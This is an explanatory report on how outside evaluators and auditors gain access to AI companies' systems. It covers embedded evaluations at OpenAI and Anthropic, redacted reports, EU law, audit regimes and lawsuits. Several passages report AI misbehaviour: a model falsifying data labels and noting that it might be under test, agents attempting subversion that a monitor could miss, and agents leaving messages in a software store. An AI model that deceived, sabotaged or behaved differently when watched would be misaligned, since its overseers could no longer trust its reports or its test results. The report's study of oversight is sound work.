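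OpenAI defends the programme as a first step. It told NPR that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said that OpenAI was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest.

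Starting with limited pilots is reasonable. Each new person with broad access makes a leak more likely, and evaluators are targets themselves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. The argument about missing standards is less convincing, because the AI Evaluator Forum had published minimum conditions two months earlier and Anthropic had already given METR wider access. None of this changes what Altman promised, and Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

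### Using what employees say

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo Research that her team ignored a warning during training. To publish this, Apollo Research can either find independent proof, such as a record of the warning, or ask OpenAI to confirm the statement formally, which OpenAI calls attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

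Attestation protects the company and readers from remarks that are mistaken or out of context. But it works worst for unwritten information, which is what makes interviews valuable. It may also discourage people from speaking, since the company learns from a request for confirmation that someone has talked, and in a small team it may be easy to guess who.

Employees have reason to be careful about sharing information with outsiders. In 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, over an alleged leak of confidential information. Aschenbrenner said that he had shared a brainstorming document on safety and security with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing the sensitive parts, and that this was normal practice. By his account, the company objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also believed that his memo to the board about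 weak security had counted against him. OpenAI replied that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal and that it disagreed with many of his claims about its work. Under Anthropic's agreement, the company openly encourages its staff to share information with METR, which should make it harder to punish them for doing so.

### Independence without a fee

Pymetrics paid its auditors in advance to avoid influencing them. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though developers give it access and free use of their models. It can afford this because it raises money elsewhere, including commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

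Refusing payment removes one reason to please a developer but leaves others. A month before Anthropic announced its agreement, Gyges argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on the company. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges thinks rules like those for accountants would require METR to withdraw. The other objections are that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can end the access whenever it wants.

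METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. In May 2026, it published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI. METR criticised the survey's sample size and wording, among other things, and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that Anthropic helped with the review by sharing five passages missing from the public version and a draft of its own internal review, and by answering more than two dozen questions.

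Gyges's point about revocable access still stands despite that record. METR got more access after publishing the criticism, but Anthropic could respond differently to a finding that threatened a major release. An evaluator that had spent months building a team around one company's systems would then have a lot to lose.

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter addresses this problem directly. It sets out five minimum conditions:

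1. Evaluators are independent. They have full editorial control, no significant other business with the company, and no payment that depends on their findings.
2. Each company uses several evaluators with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their findings, methods and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company can redact material only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety.
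4. The company does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and their funding continues even if they make some.
5. Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, apart from customers' and other third parties' sensitive data, and can talk to staff one to one.

Several signatories would benefit from these conditions, including Transluce chief executive Jacob Steinhardt and a member of METR's policy staff. But many others, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have no obvious stake in such contracts.

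OpenAI does well on the second condition, with four organisations that have different specialities. It clearly falls short of the fifth, and its right to redact non-public information is much broader than the third allows. Anthropic comes close to meeting the fifth for METR's team. The fourth condition is the hardest for any voluntary agreement to meet, because the company can always retaliate by withdrawing access.

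### Turning access into evidence

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the US think tank Brookings, responded to the September pledges by asking how to make sure that the results are useful. An outside test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earlier that month illustrates the problem. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of the model and could see its chain of thought on two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, against 36% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but in 41% to 51% of samples it mentioned that it might be in a test. Given this and the short time available, Apollo Research concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

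More access would help only if evaluators knew how to use it. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, made a similar point about METR's work at Anthropic, stressing evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat (reported in EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

OpenAI organises outside safety assessment around claims. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the principles that the company published in September. A safety claim is a specific statement about a model that can be tested against evidence, and it should state its conditions, assumptions and limits. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Outside assessors then check whether the evidence supports the claims and whether staff followed the conditions.

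Apollo Research's pilot relies on restricted access agreed with the developer. It will test the four claims from Apollo's earlier proposal on scheming, which concern training, strong tests, internal use and monitoring. One report will cover the claim about training, and a second will cover the other three.

The claim about internal use shows why assessors need to choose some of the records themselves. Suppose a company's monitor flags 10,000 of a million transcripts of agents at work, and 50 of those turn out to contain real attempts at subversion. An assessor who reads only the flagged transcripts will find only those 50. If the assessor also reads 3,000 of the other 990,000, chosen at random, and finds no attempts, the rate among the unflagged transcripts could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, so the monitor may have missed almost 1,000 attempts. A tighter limit would require reading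 more transcripts or finding a better way to search them.

Testing claims gives clear answers and limits how much the company has to reveal. Ahmad defends OpenAI's programme on the grounds that assessors testing a particular claim do not need everything an employee can see. But assessors may test only the claims someone has thought to make. Before July 2026, a list of claims about OpenAI's agents would probably not have included one about leaving messages in a software store. Von Arx values interviews because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. The two approaches would work better together, with most of the effort going into agreed claims and at least one evaluator free to investigate beyond them.

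### METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

The most important result of embedded access so far concerns how quickly Anthropic's models are improving, and how much of that is due to AI doing the research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

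METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate. It based the main calculation on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. METR compared how fast this number had risen since October 2025 with how fast it had risen between March 2024 and October 2025:

speed-up = (growth per year since October 2025) / (growth per year before).

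The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in about two.

The result depends heavily on the method of calculation. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, just outside the confidence interval. METR suggested that this might be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to these tests than its competitors' models. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. That wider range is a better guide than the confidence interval, which reflects only the uncertainty within one method.

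METR also estimated that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but acknowledged that this was a guess. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Anthropic had a broader right to redact this assessment than it has under the terms it announced in October. Its redactions removed most of the strongest evidence, and Anthropic said they protected information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

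### What readers can conclude from a redacted report

Readers of METR's report can't weigh most of the best evidence themselves, but they learn that a competent outsider did and what it concluded. How far that should change their minds depends on how often the outsider would reach the same conclusion if it were false. Suppose an evaluator would report that progress had doubled 80% of the time if it had, and 20% of the time if it had not. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so a reader who started at 50% should now think a doubling 80% likely. If the company preferred that answer and the evaluator leaned towards it, the evaluator might report a doubling 50% of the time when there had been none. The ratio would be only 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and the reader should end up at about 62%.

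These figures are invented, but they show why evaluators' independence matters more when the evidence is secret. Readers of a full report can check the reasoning even if they distrust the evaluators, but without the evidence they have to decide how far to trust them.

In this case it isn't clear which answer Anthropic would have preferred. Rapid progress appeals to customers and investors, but METR's report led to calls for new regulation. Anthropic has since said it broadly agrees with the conclusions. Its agreement makes a major error less likely, though the company may share some of METR's blind spots.

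Evidence that explains how AI speeds up research is likely to be the most useful both to METR and to a competitor, so Anthropic would have had reason to redact much of the best evidence even if it had nothing embarrassing to hide. But a company hiding bad news could also say it was protecting its secrets, and readers could not tell the difference. They depend on METR's right to say whether its findings rest on the redacted material. METR also warned that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so other experts who saw it might reach a different conclusion.

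Even a heavily redacted report can correct what a company has told the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR could read but the public could not, was less definite and less reassuring. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and although the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, it added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

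On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. The company refused on 4 December. Replying for Anthropic in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

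Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter also headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He argued that commercial sensitivity may justify withholding material from publication but does not prevent a company from showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. If Anthropic agreed, a second group of outsiders could compare METR's conclusions with the evidence, although the committee would need technical advisers to do this well. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions applies much less to MPs bound to secrecy than to the public, unless the company doubts that they would keep the report secret.

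## Access that the law compels

Byrne asked Anthropic for its evidence by letter, and Anthropic was able to refuse. Some regulators, auditors and litigants, however, have a legal right of access, and a company that refuses them risks a fine or a court sanction. Most of these rights belong to public authorities. Outside auditors usually gain access this way only when an authority appoints them or a law requires the company to hire them.

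| Law | Who gets access | To what | When | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 74 | National product regulators | Documentation and datasets; source code as a last resort | When they need it to check a high-risk system | Penalties set by each member state |
| EU AI Act, Article 75a | The EU's AI Office, with help from auditors it appoints | Premises in the EU, records, staff, the system itself | When checking the systems it supervises, such as a chatbot running on its maker's own model | Fines, plus daily penalties |
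| EU AI Act, Article 77 | Equality bodies and other rights authorities | Documentation, through the national regulator | When they need it to do their job | The national regulator has to press the company |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The European Commission and experts it appoints | A general-purpose model, possibly including its weights | When documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
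| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | An auditor that the platform hires | All relevant data and premises, and answers to questions | Every year | A fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | An auditor that the employer or vendor hires | Nothing specified, though the audit needs pass rates by group | Within a year before the employer uses the tool | No penalty for refusing the auditor; the employer can be fined for using an unaudited tool |
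| US civil procedure | The other side in a lawsuit, and its experts | Relevant evidence, in proportion to the case | Once a lawsuit is under way | Court sanctions |

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes many systems used in hiring, welfare, policing and similar areas as high-risk. Each member state has market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale comply with EU law. Article 74 requires the developer of a high-risk system to give these authorities full access to its documentation and its training, validation and testing datasets, as far as the authorities need them for their work.

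The authority can demand source code only if it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after it has exhausted tests and checks based on the developer's data and documents, or found them insufficient. This sequence works well for a question about pass rates, which can't be answered from source code, but less well for finding hidden features. The program sold by the imaginary vendor Birch contained an unused component that guessed applicants' sex, and no test of the program's answers could have revealed it. To get the code, an authority would have to argue that testing was insufficient before it had any sign of a problem.

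Article 74 has applied since 2 August 2026, but authorities can make little use of it yet because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act from 27 July, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the requirements take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

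European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil society groups, opposed the amendments. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), EDRi and eight other organisations argue that the delay rewards companies for launching systems before the deadline. This incentive matters to auditors as much as the delay itself, because if a vendor starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and never changes it much, the authorities may never be able to use Article 74 to examine its training data.

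Article 77 originally let equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights request documentation directly from companies. Under the amendments, they request it from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the company where necessary and pass it on "without undue delay". If the documents don't show whether a system has broken equality law, the rights body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test.

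EDRi argues that the extra step could delay access and weaken independent oversight, especially of systems used by police and migration authorities. But a product regulator may know better which technical documents to ask for, and the new text requires the two authorities to help each other. Rights bodies also keep any powers they have under other laws. Still, a body investigating discrimination now depends on another authority with its own priorities and staff shortages. Before the amendments passed, IHREC, Ireland's human rights and equality commission, was asking for changes to official guidance so that bodies like itself could promptly obtain, understand and use the documents.

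### Inspections by the AI Office

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The amendments also have it supervise most systems whose developer also built the underlying model, and AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. For example, the AI Office supervises a hiring tool sold by the company that developed the tool's model, while the national authority supervises a hiring tool that a vendor builds on another company's model.

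The AI Office's inspectors can enter business premises, copy records, seal rooms and ask staff to explain facts or documents. These powers are much stronger than those of the evaluators embedded at OpenAI. Apollo Research, for instance, can speak freely only to employees on an approved list. The AI Office can also appoint outside experts and auditors, and it can order a company to keep data, which would be useful after an incident, when logs may soon disappear.

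The main limit is that inspectors can enter only premises in the EU, while the leading American developers do most of their research elsewhere. Inspectors can't, for example, question engineers at a San Francisco office about a warning their team ignored. The AI Office can still inspect remotely and order companies to explain their systems, and a company that refuses faces daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

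### Evaluating general-purpose models

A separate power covers general-purpose models themselves. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model when the information it has requested from the developer isn't enough to judge compliance with the Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must first consult the board of member states' representatives, and it may talk to the developer about its tests and safeguards before demanding access.

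The Act mentions access through an API, other technical means and source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, specifies that the European Commission can ask for model weights, access to the computers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while using it. Access can include everything the developer's own employees have. This is white-box access with some outside-the-box access. The developer must not impose restrictions that materially impede the evaluation.

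The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of what the evaluators do, so that the company cannot learn the test questions or prepare a defence before the evaluators finish. Researchers using a platform's secure environment under the Digital Services Act have no such protection.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf, choosing them through an open call, from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel. In judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, as well as contracts with any AI developer during at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have recent agreements with developers. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude them, but the organisations with the most experience of inspecting these models may find it hardest to show that they are independent.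 Developers can object to an expert, and the Commission may, but need not, end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert doesn't qualify.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, it can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to provide access. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market while it investigates, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. This may persuade developers to provide access more effectively than the fine, which a developer expecting large profits from a release could afford to pay.

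The experts appointed for these evaluations examine what the Commission wants examined, and confidentiality rules cover what they see. An expert who noticed something outside the scope of the evaluation could report it to the Commission but would have no right to publish it.

### What the Code of Practice promises

The EU published a Code of Practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that following the code is voluntary and that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all of it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the promises to outside evaluators, and Meta refused to sign.

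Signatories of the Code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the models that could pose systemic risks. Evaluators should get adequate access, including, where appropriate, to activations, gradients, word probabilities, the chain of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They should also get relevant training data and earlier test results. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests, not as a minimum. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, which would be far too short by that standard.

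A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none. The second exception could become important, because the search can consist of a public call open for 20 business days. Few organisations can test the most capable models, and a developer that offers poor terms might attract none of them. It would then have to account for the extra uncertainty, but could still release the model.

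After release, signatories also promise to give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators free access, including to the chain of thought and a version with few safeguards. They promise not to retaliate legally or technically against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing people's data. A company's disclosure policy can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. This resembles the safe harbour Longpre and colleagues proposed, except that the company still chooses the evaluators, using criteria it has to publish.

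The AI Office gets more information than the public does. Signatories must send it a report on each model's risks, with redactions only where national security law requires them, and the report must cover what outside evaluators found. The AI Office could therefore compare a developer's private account with its public one, as METR did with Anthropic's August risk report. But an evaluator who receives poor access can't enforce the Code, so the best option is to tell the AI Office, which can itself demand information or access.

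### No general right for researchers or civil society

None of these provisions lets a university researcher or a campaign group demand data from a company. An academic can join the scientific panel or answer the Commission's call for experts, but then works for the Commission. Anyone with reason to believe that a company has broken the Act can complain to an authority, and the AI Office can act on a complaint. The accused company then has a right to see most of the AI Office's file before the Office rules against it, but the Act gives the complainant no equivalent right.

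Outsiders can use the public register of high-risk systems, but the amendments removed some useful information from it. A company can decide that its system is not high-risk even though it is used in an area such as hiring. The company must still register the system, but no longer has to state publicly why it considers the system exempt or in which countries the system is on the market. An auditor could therefore learn from the register that a company had exempted its hiring tool, but could not judge whether the reason was good. EDRi notes that the Commission had wanted to abolish this registration requirement altogether.

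Under the Digital Services Act, researchers can apply for platform data themselves, although the procedure has been slow so far. To study the same company's AI system under the AI Act, however, a researcher has to persuade an authority to investigate and then hope that it publishes its findings.

### Yearly audits of online platforms

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. They must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, answer its questions and not hamper its work. The auditor must not have provided the platform with certain other services in the previous 12 months, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result.

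This broad access covers both data and process and, unlike METR's, doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. But an auditor that meets resistance can't impose a fine. It has to explain in its report what it couldn't examine, and the Commission then decides whether to act. The platform also chooses the auditor and can replace it the following year, which gives the auditor some reason to settle disagreements quietly.

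Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024, most of them written by large accounting and consulting firms. In some, the auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. This left readers without an independent opinion on the duties where they had most reason to want one, though it is understandable, because the legal standard was in dispute and the company's lawyers had reason to be careful. A list of what an auditor could not conclude is still useful because regulators can use it to decide where to look, and the contract for a voluntary audit may not allow such a list.

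### Bias audits in New York City

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. These employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity, and publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates either each group's pass rate or the share of the group scoring above the median, and divides it by the highest group's rate. Unlike pymetrics' own test, the audit must also cover combinations of sex and ethnicity.

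However, the law puts the duty on the employer and gives the auditor no right to anyone's data. The vendor may hold the scores while the employer holds the applicants' details, and each can refer the auditor to the other. If there isn't enough data on real applicants, the auditor can use test data, but the summary must explain why and say where the data came from. The auditor can therefore complete an audit without learning how the tool treated any actual applicant.

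For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves, Jacob Metcalf, Alayna Kennedy and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in the audits, and found that employers and vendors had withheld data that auditors needed. A legal duty to be audited therefore doesn't guarantee the auditor access, though 16 interviews can't establish how often companies withheld data. The interviewees also disagreed so widely about what an auditor should do that the researchers distinguished four roles. The study concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing system, partly because it defined "automated employment decision tool" and "independent auditor" poorly.

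Employers could also avoid publishing anything. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or can overrule a human's conclusion, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet this test. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found only 18 published audits and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. They could not tell whether an employer that had published no audit was breaking the law, did not use such a tool, or had decided that its tool fell outside the law.

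Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. This is weak evidence that New York's hiring tools are fair, because an employer with a bad result can stop using the tool, or reconsider whether the law covers it, instead of publishing. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, 40 get a ratio below 0.8, and 36 of those never publish. The public will see 64 audits, 60 of them with ratios of at least 0.8. Nobody can calculate the real figures without knowing how many audits went unpublished.

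Enforcement has been light. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, though each day of using an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city's consumer agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

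### State laws on advanced models

California's and New York's laws on the most capable models require less than Local Law 144 does, because legislators removed the audit requirements before the laws took effect.

California came closest to compelling this kind of access in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and give that auditor the unredacted material needed for the work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Its successor, SB 53, initially required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

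California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, report how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing the model's catastrophic risks. A developer that used none can apparently comply by saying so. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, for example when a developer breaks its published framework, but it can't penalize a developer for turning an evaluator away.

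An early version of New York's RAISE Act also required yearly independent audits, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and amendments in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee these developers. A Michigan bill introduced in June 2025 also proposed yearly third-party audits.

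California and New York will therefore learn about some incidents and can check whether developers follow their own published rules. But neither state's law gives outside auditors a right of access, so developers still decide whether to invite them.

### Government testers who depend on goodwill

Being a government body doesn't guarantee access. The UK's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023 under a different name, has considerable expertise and money, but the leading developers that have let it test models before release did so voluntarily.

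In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a senior US official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure first, and that the policy applied "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model, offering it only to organisations in the US. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month the company had not submitted a model.

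The US government dropped the request within weeks. The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026), and the UK government said the next day that its access would continue. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but warned that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

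The institute therefore lost early access to at least one important model without having done anything wrong, and neither it nor the British government had a legal way to regain that access. Private evaluators have no legal recourse either, and they can't ask a minister to lobby the White House. The American government's own pre-release tests of models from Google, Microsoft and xAI also depend on agreements with the companies.

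A regulator with legal powers would not be completely safe from such pressure. If the US government told a developer to withhold a model and the European Commission demanded access to it, the developer would have to disobey one of them. The Commission could impose a fine or keep the model out of the EU, whereas the British institute could do neither. But voluntary testing can happen earlier. Developers have let the institute examine models before release, while the AI Act's rules mainly concern models that companies place on the EU market and may not cover a model used only inside a company.

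### Evidence in lawsuits

A lawsuit can give people access to company records they could not otherwise see. In US civil cases, each side can demand documents, data and testimony from the other through a process called discovery. The evidence must be relevant, and the effort of producing it must be proportionate to the case. The parties can also subpoena outsiders, so an applicant who sues an employer can seek records from the vendor of its hiring tool. If a party disobeys a discovery order, the judge can order it to pay costs, treat disputed facts as proven or decide the case against it.

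Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let the age claims proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. She later ordered Workday to provide a list of customers that had switched on certain AI features, so that these applicants could be found. Local Law 144 had not revealed which employers used these features, and without the order an applicant would have had little chance of finding out.

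Discovery can also give litigants access to the systems themselves. In the *New York Times*'s copyright case, OpenAI let the newspaper's experts search its training data on computers that OpenAI controlled. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order requiring the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had objected that almost all of them were irrelevant and that the order threatened its users' privacy. No voluntary auditor is known to have obtained anything similar from OpenAI on that scale.

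Access to source code has exposed faults too. In 2016 a federal judge ordered New York City's medical examiner to give a defendant's lawyers the code of a program that estimated the likelihood that a suspect's DNA was in a mixed sample. Their expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program left some data out of its calculations, an omission the office had not disclosed. The office stood by the program. The code became public in October 2017, after ProPublica asked the judge to release it.

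That delay is typical, because courts often restrict what experts can do with the evidence. An expert who finds a serious problem may be unable to warn anyone outside the case, and a settlement can keep the evidence secret permanently. Litigation also requires someone with a legal claim, money and several years to spare. Each side's experts look for evidence that helps their side, so their findings need more checking than an independent auditor's. The other side's experts will usually try to do that checking.

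European courts have generally offered less access of this kind, but a new EU directive on product liability will change this in some cases. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A person who presents a plausible claim for compensation can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The directive covers harms such as injury, property damage and data loss, but a rejected job applicant alleging discrimination would have to rely on other laws.

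## Trade secrets, security and privacy as grounds for refusing access

Most companies that refuse auditors access cite trade secrets, security or privacy. OpenAI told a court that handing over 20 million conversations would threaten its users' privacy, and Anthropic told Byrne that its evidence was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. The risks are usually real, but many of them justify only limits on what an auditor may copy or publish, not a complete refusal of access.

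### What trade secret law protects

In December 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued California over AB 2013, a law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and described its datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

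The trade secret argument is strongest against publication, because publishing a trade secret destroys it and no court can restore it. EU law protects information that people in the field don't generally know or have easy access to, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. US federal law has a similar definition.

A company can show a secret formula to an auditor in confidence and still keep it secret. Companies routinely share secrets with employees, suppliers and consultants who have signed non-disclosure agreements, which are among the reasonable steps the law expects companies to take to protect their secrets. The researchers who audited pymetrics read its source code and published their findings, but the code remained secret.

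Trade secret law also has exceptions. The EU's trade secrets directive lets people study and test a product that is on public sale, unless they have validly agreed not to. It doesn't override laws that require companies to disclose secrets to the authorities in the public interest, and it protects people who reveal a secret to expose wrongdoing in the public interest. In the US, employees can disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. That protection doesn't mention outside auditors, so an employee who disclosed the same secret to one, such as METR, would take a greater risk. Some disclosure laws, however, exempt trade secrets. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes, California's privacy law requires certain businesses to submit risk assessments but not to divulge trade secrets in them.

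A company with a sound objection should be able to identify the secret and explain how a competitor would use it and why a duty of confidence isn't enough. Suppose an auditor asks the vendor of a hiring tool for its scoring formula and for the pass rates of women and men. A competitor could copy the formula but couldn't build a rival tool from pass rates of 0.20 and 0.30, so a vendor that calls those rates a trade secret is more likely to be protecting its reputation. Secrecy is also a weak reason to refuse black-box access, which exposes neither the code nor the training data.

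xAI has so far failed to be specific enough. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the lawsuit, partly because the company had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that decision on 18 November but had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The company could still win, particularly as it also argues that the law violates its constitutional rights.

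### Who decides whether a secret stays secret

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in court as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her too great a risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. The Austrian court hearing the case, however, thought the information she had received suggested she was creditworthy. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a trade secret.

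The Court of Justice of the European Union overrode that rule in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must now show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. CK was entitled to learn how the company had used her data to reach its result, but not necessarily to see the algorithm, because the judges thought a complex formula would not be an intelligible explanation. They suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

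Only the person affected by a decision has this right, so an auditor can't use it directly. Auditors can ask volunteers to request their own data and then pool the answers, as two German groups did in 2018 with reports from the credit agency SCHUFA. More importantly, under the judgment the company no longer decides whether its own claim of secrecy is valid.

In a California murder case, prosecutors relied partly on TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA mixtures, and the defendant, Martell Chubbs, asked for its source code. The trial judge ordered disclosure, but in 2015 an appeals court reversed the order and kept the code secret because Chubbs had not shown specifically why he needed it to challenge the program's results. The prosecution could point to published studies of the program's accuracy. But outsiders can't easily show a specific need, because it is hard to identify a fault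 in code they haven't read.

In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court took the opposite view of the same program. It ordered the prosecution to give the defence's experts access to the code under a protective order, which restricts who can see the evidence and what they can do with it. Experts had already found faults in the code of similar programs, including the one used by New York City's medical examiner. A protective order is usually better for an audit too, because it protects the trade secret without making the auditor prove in advance what is wrong.

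### Security and the place where the auditor works

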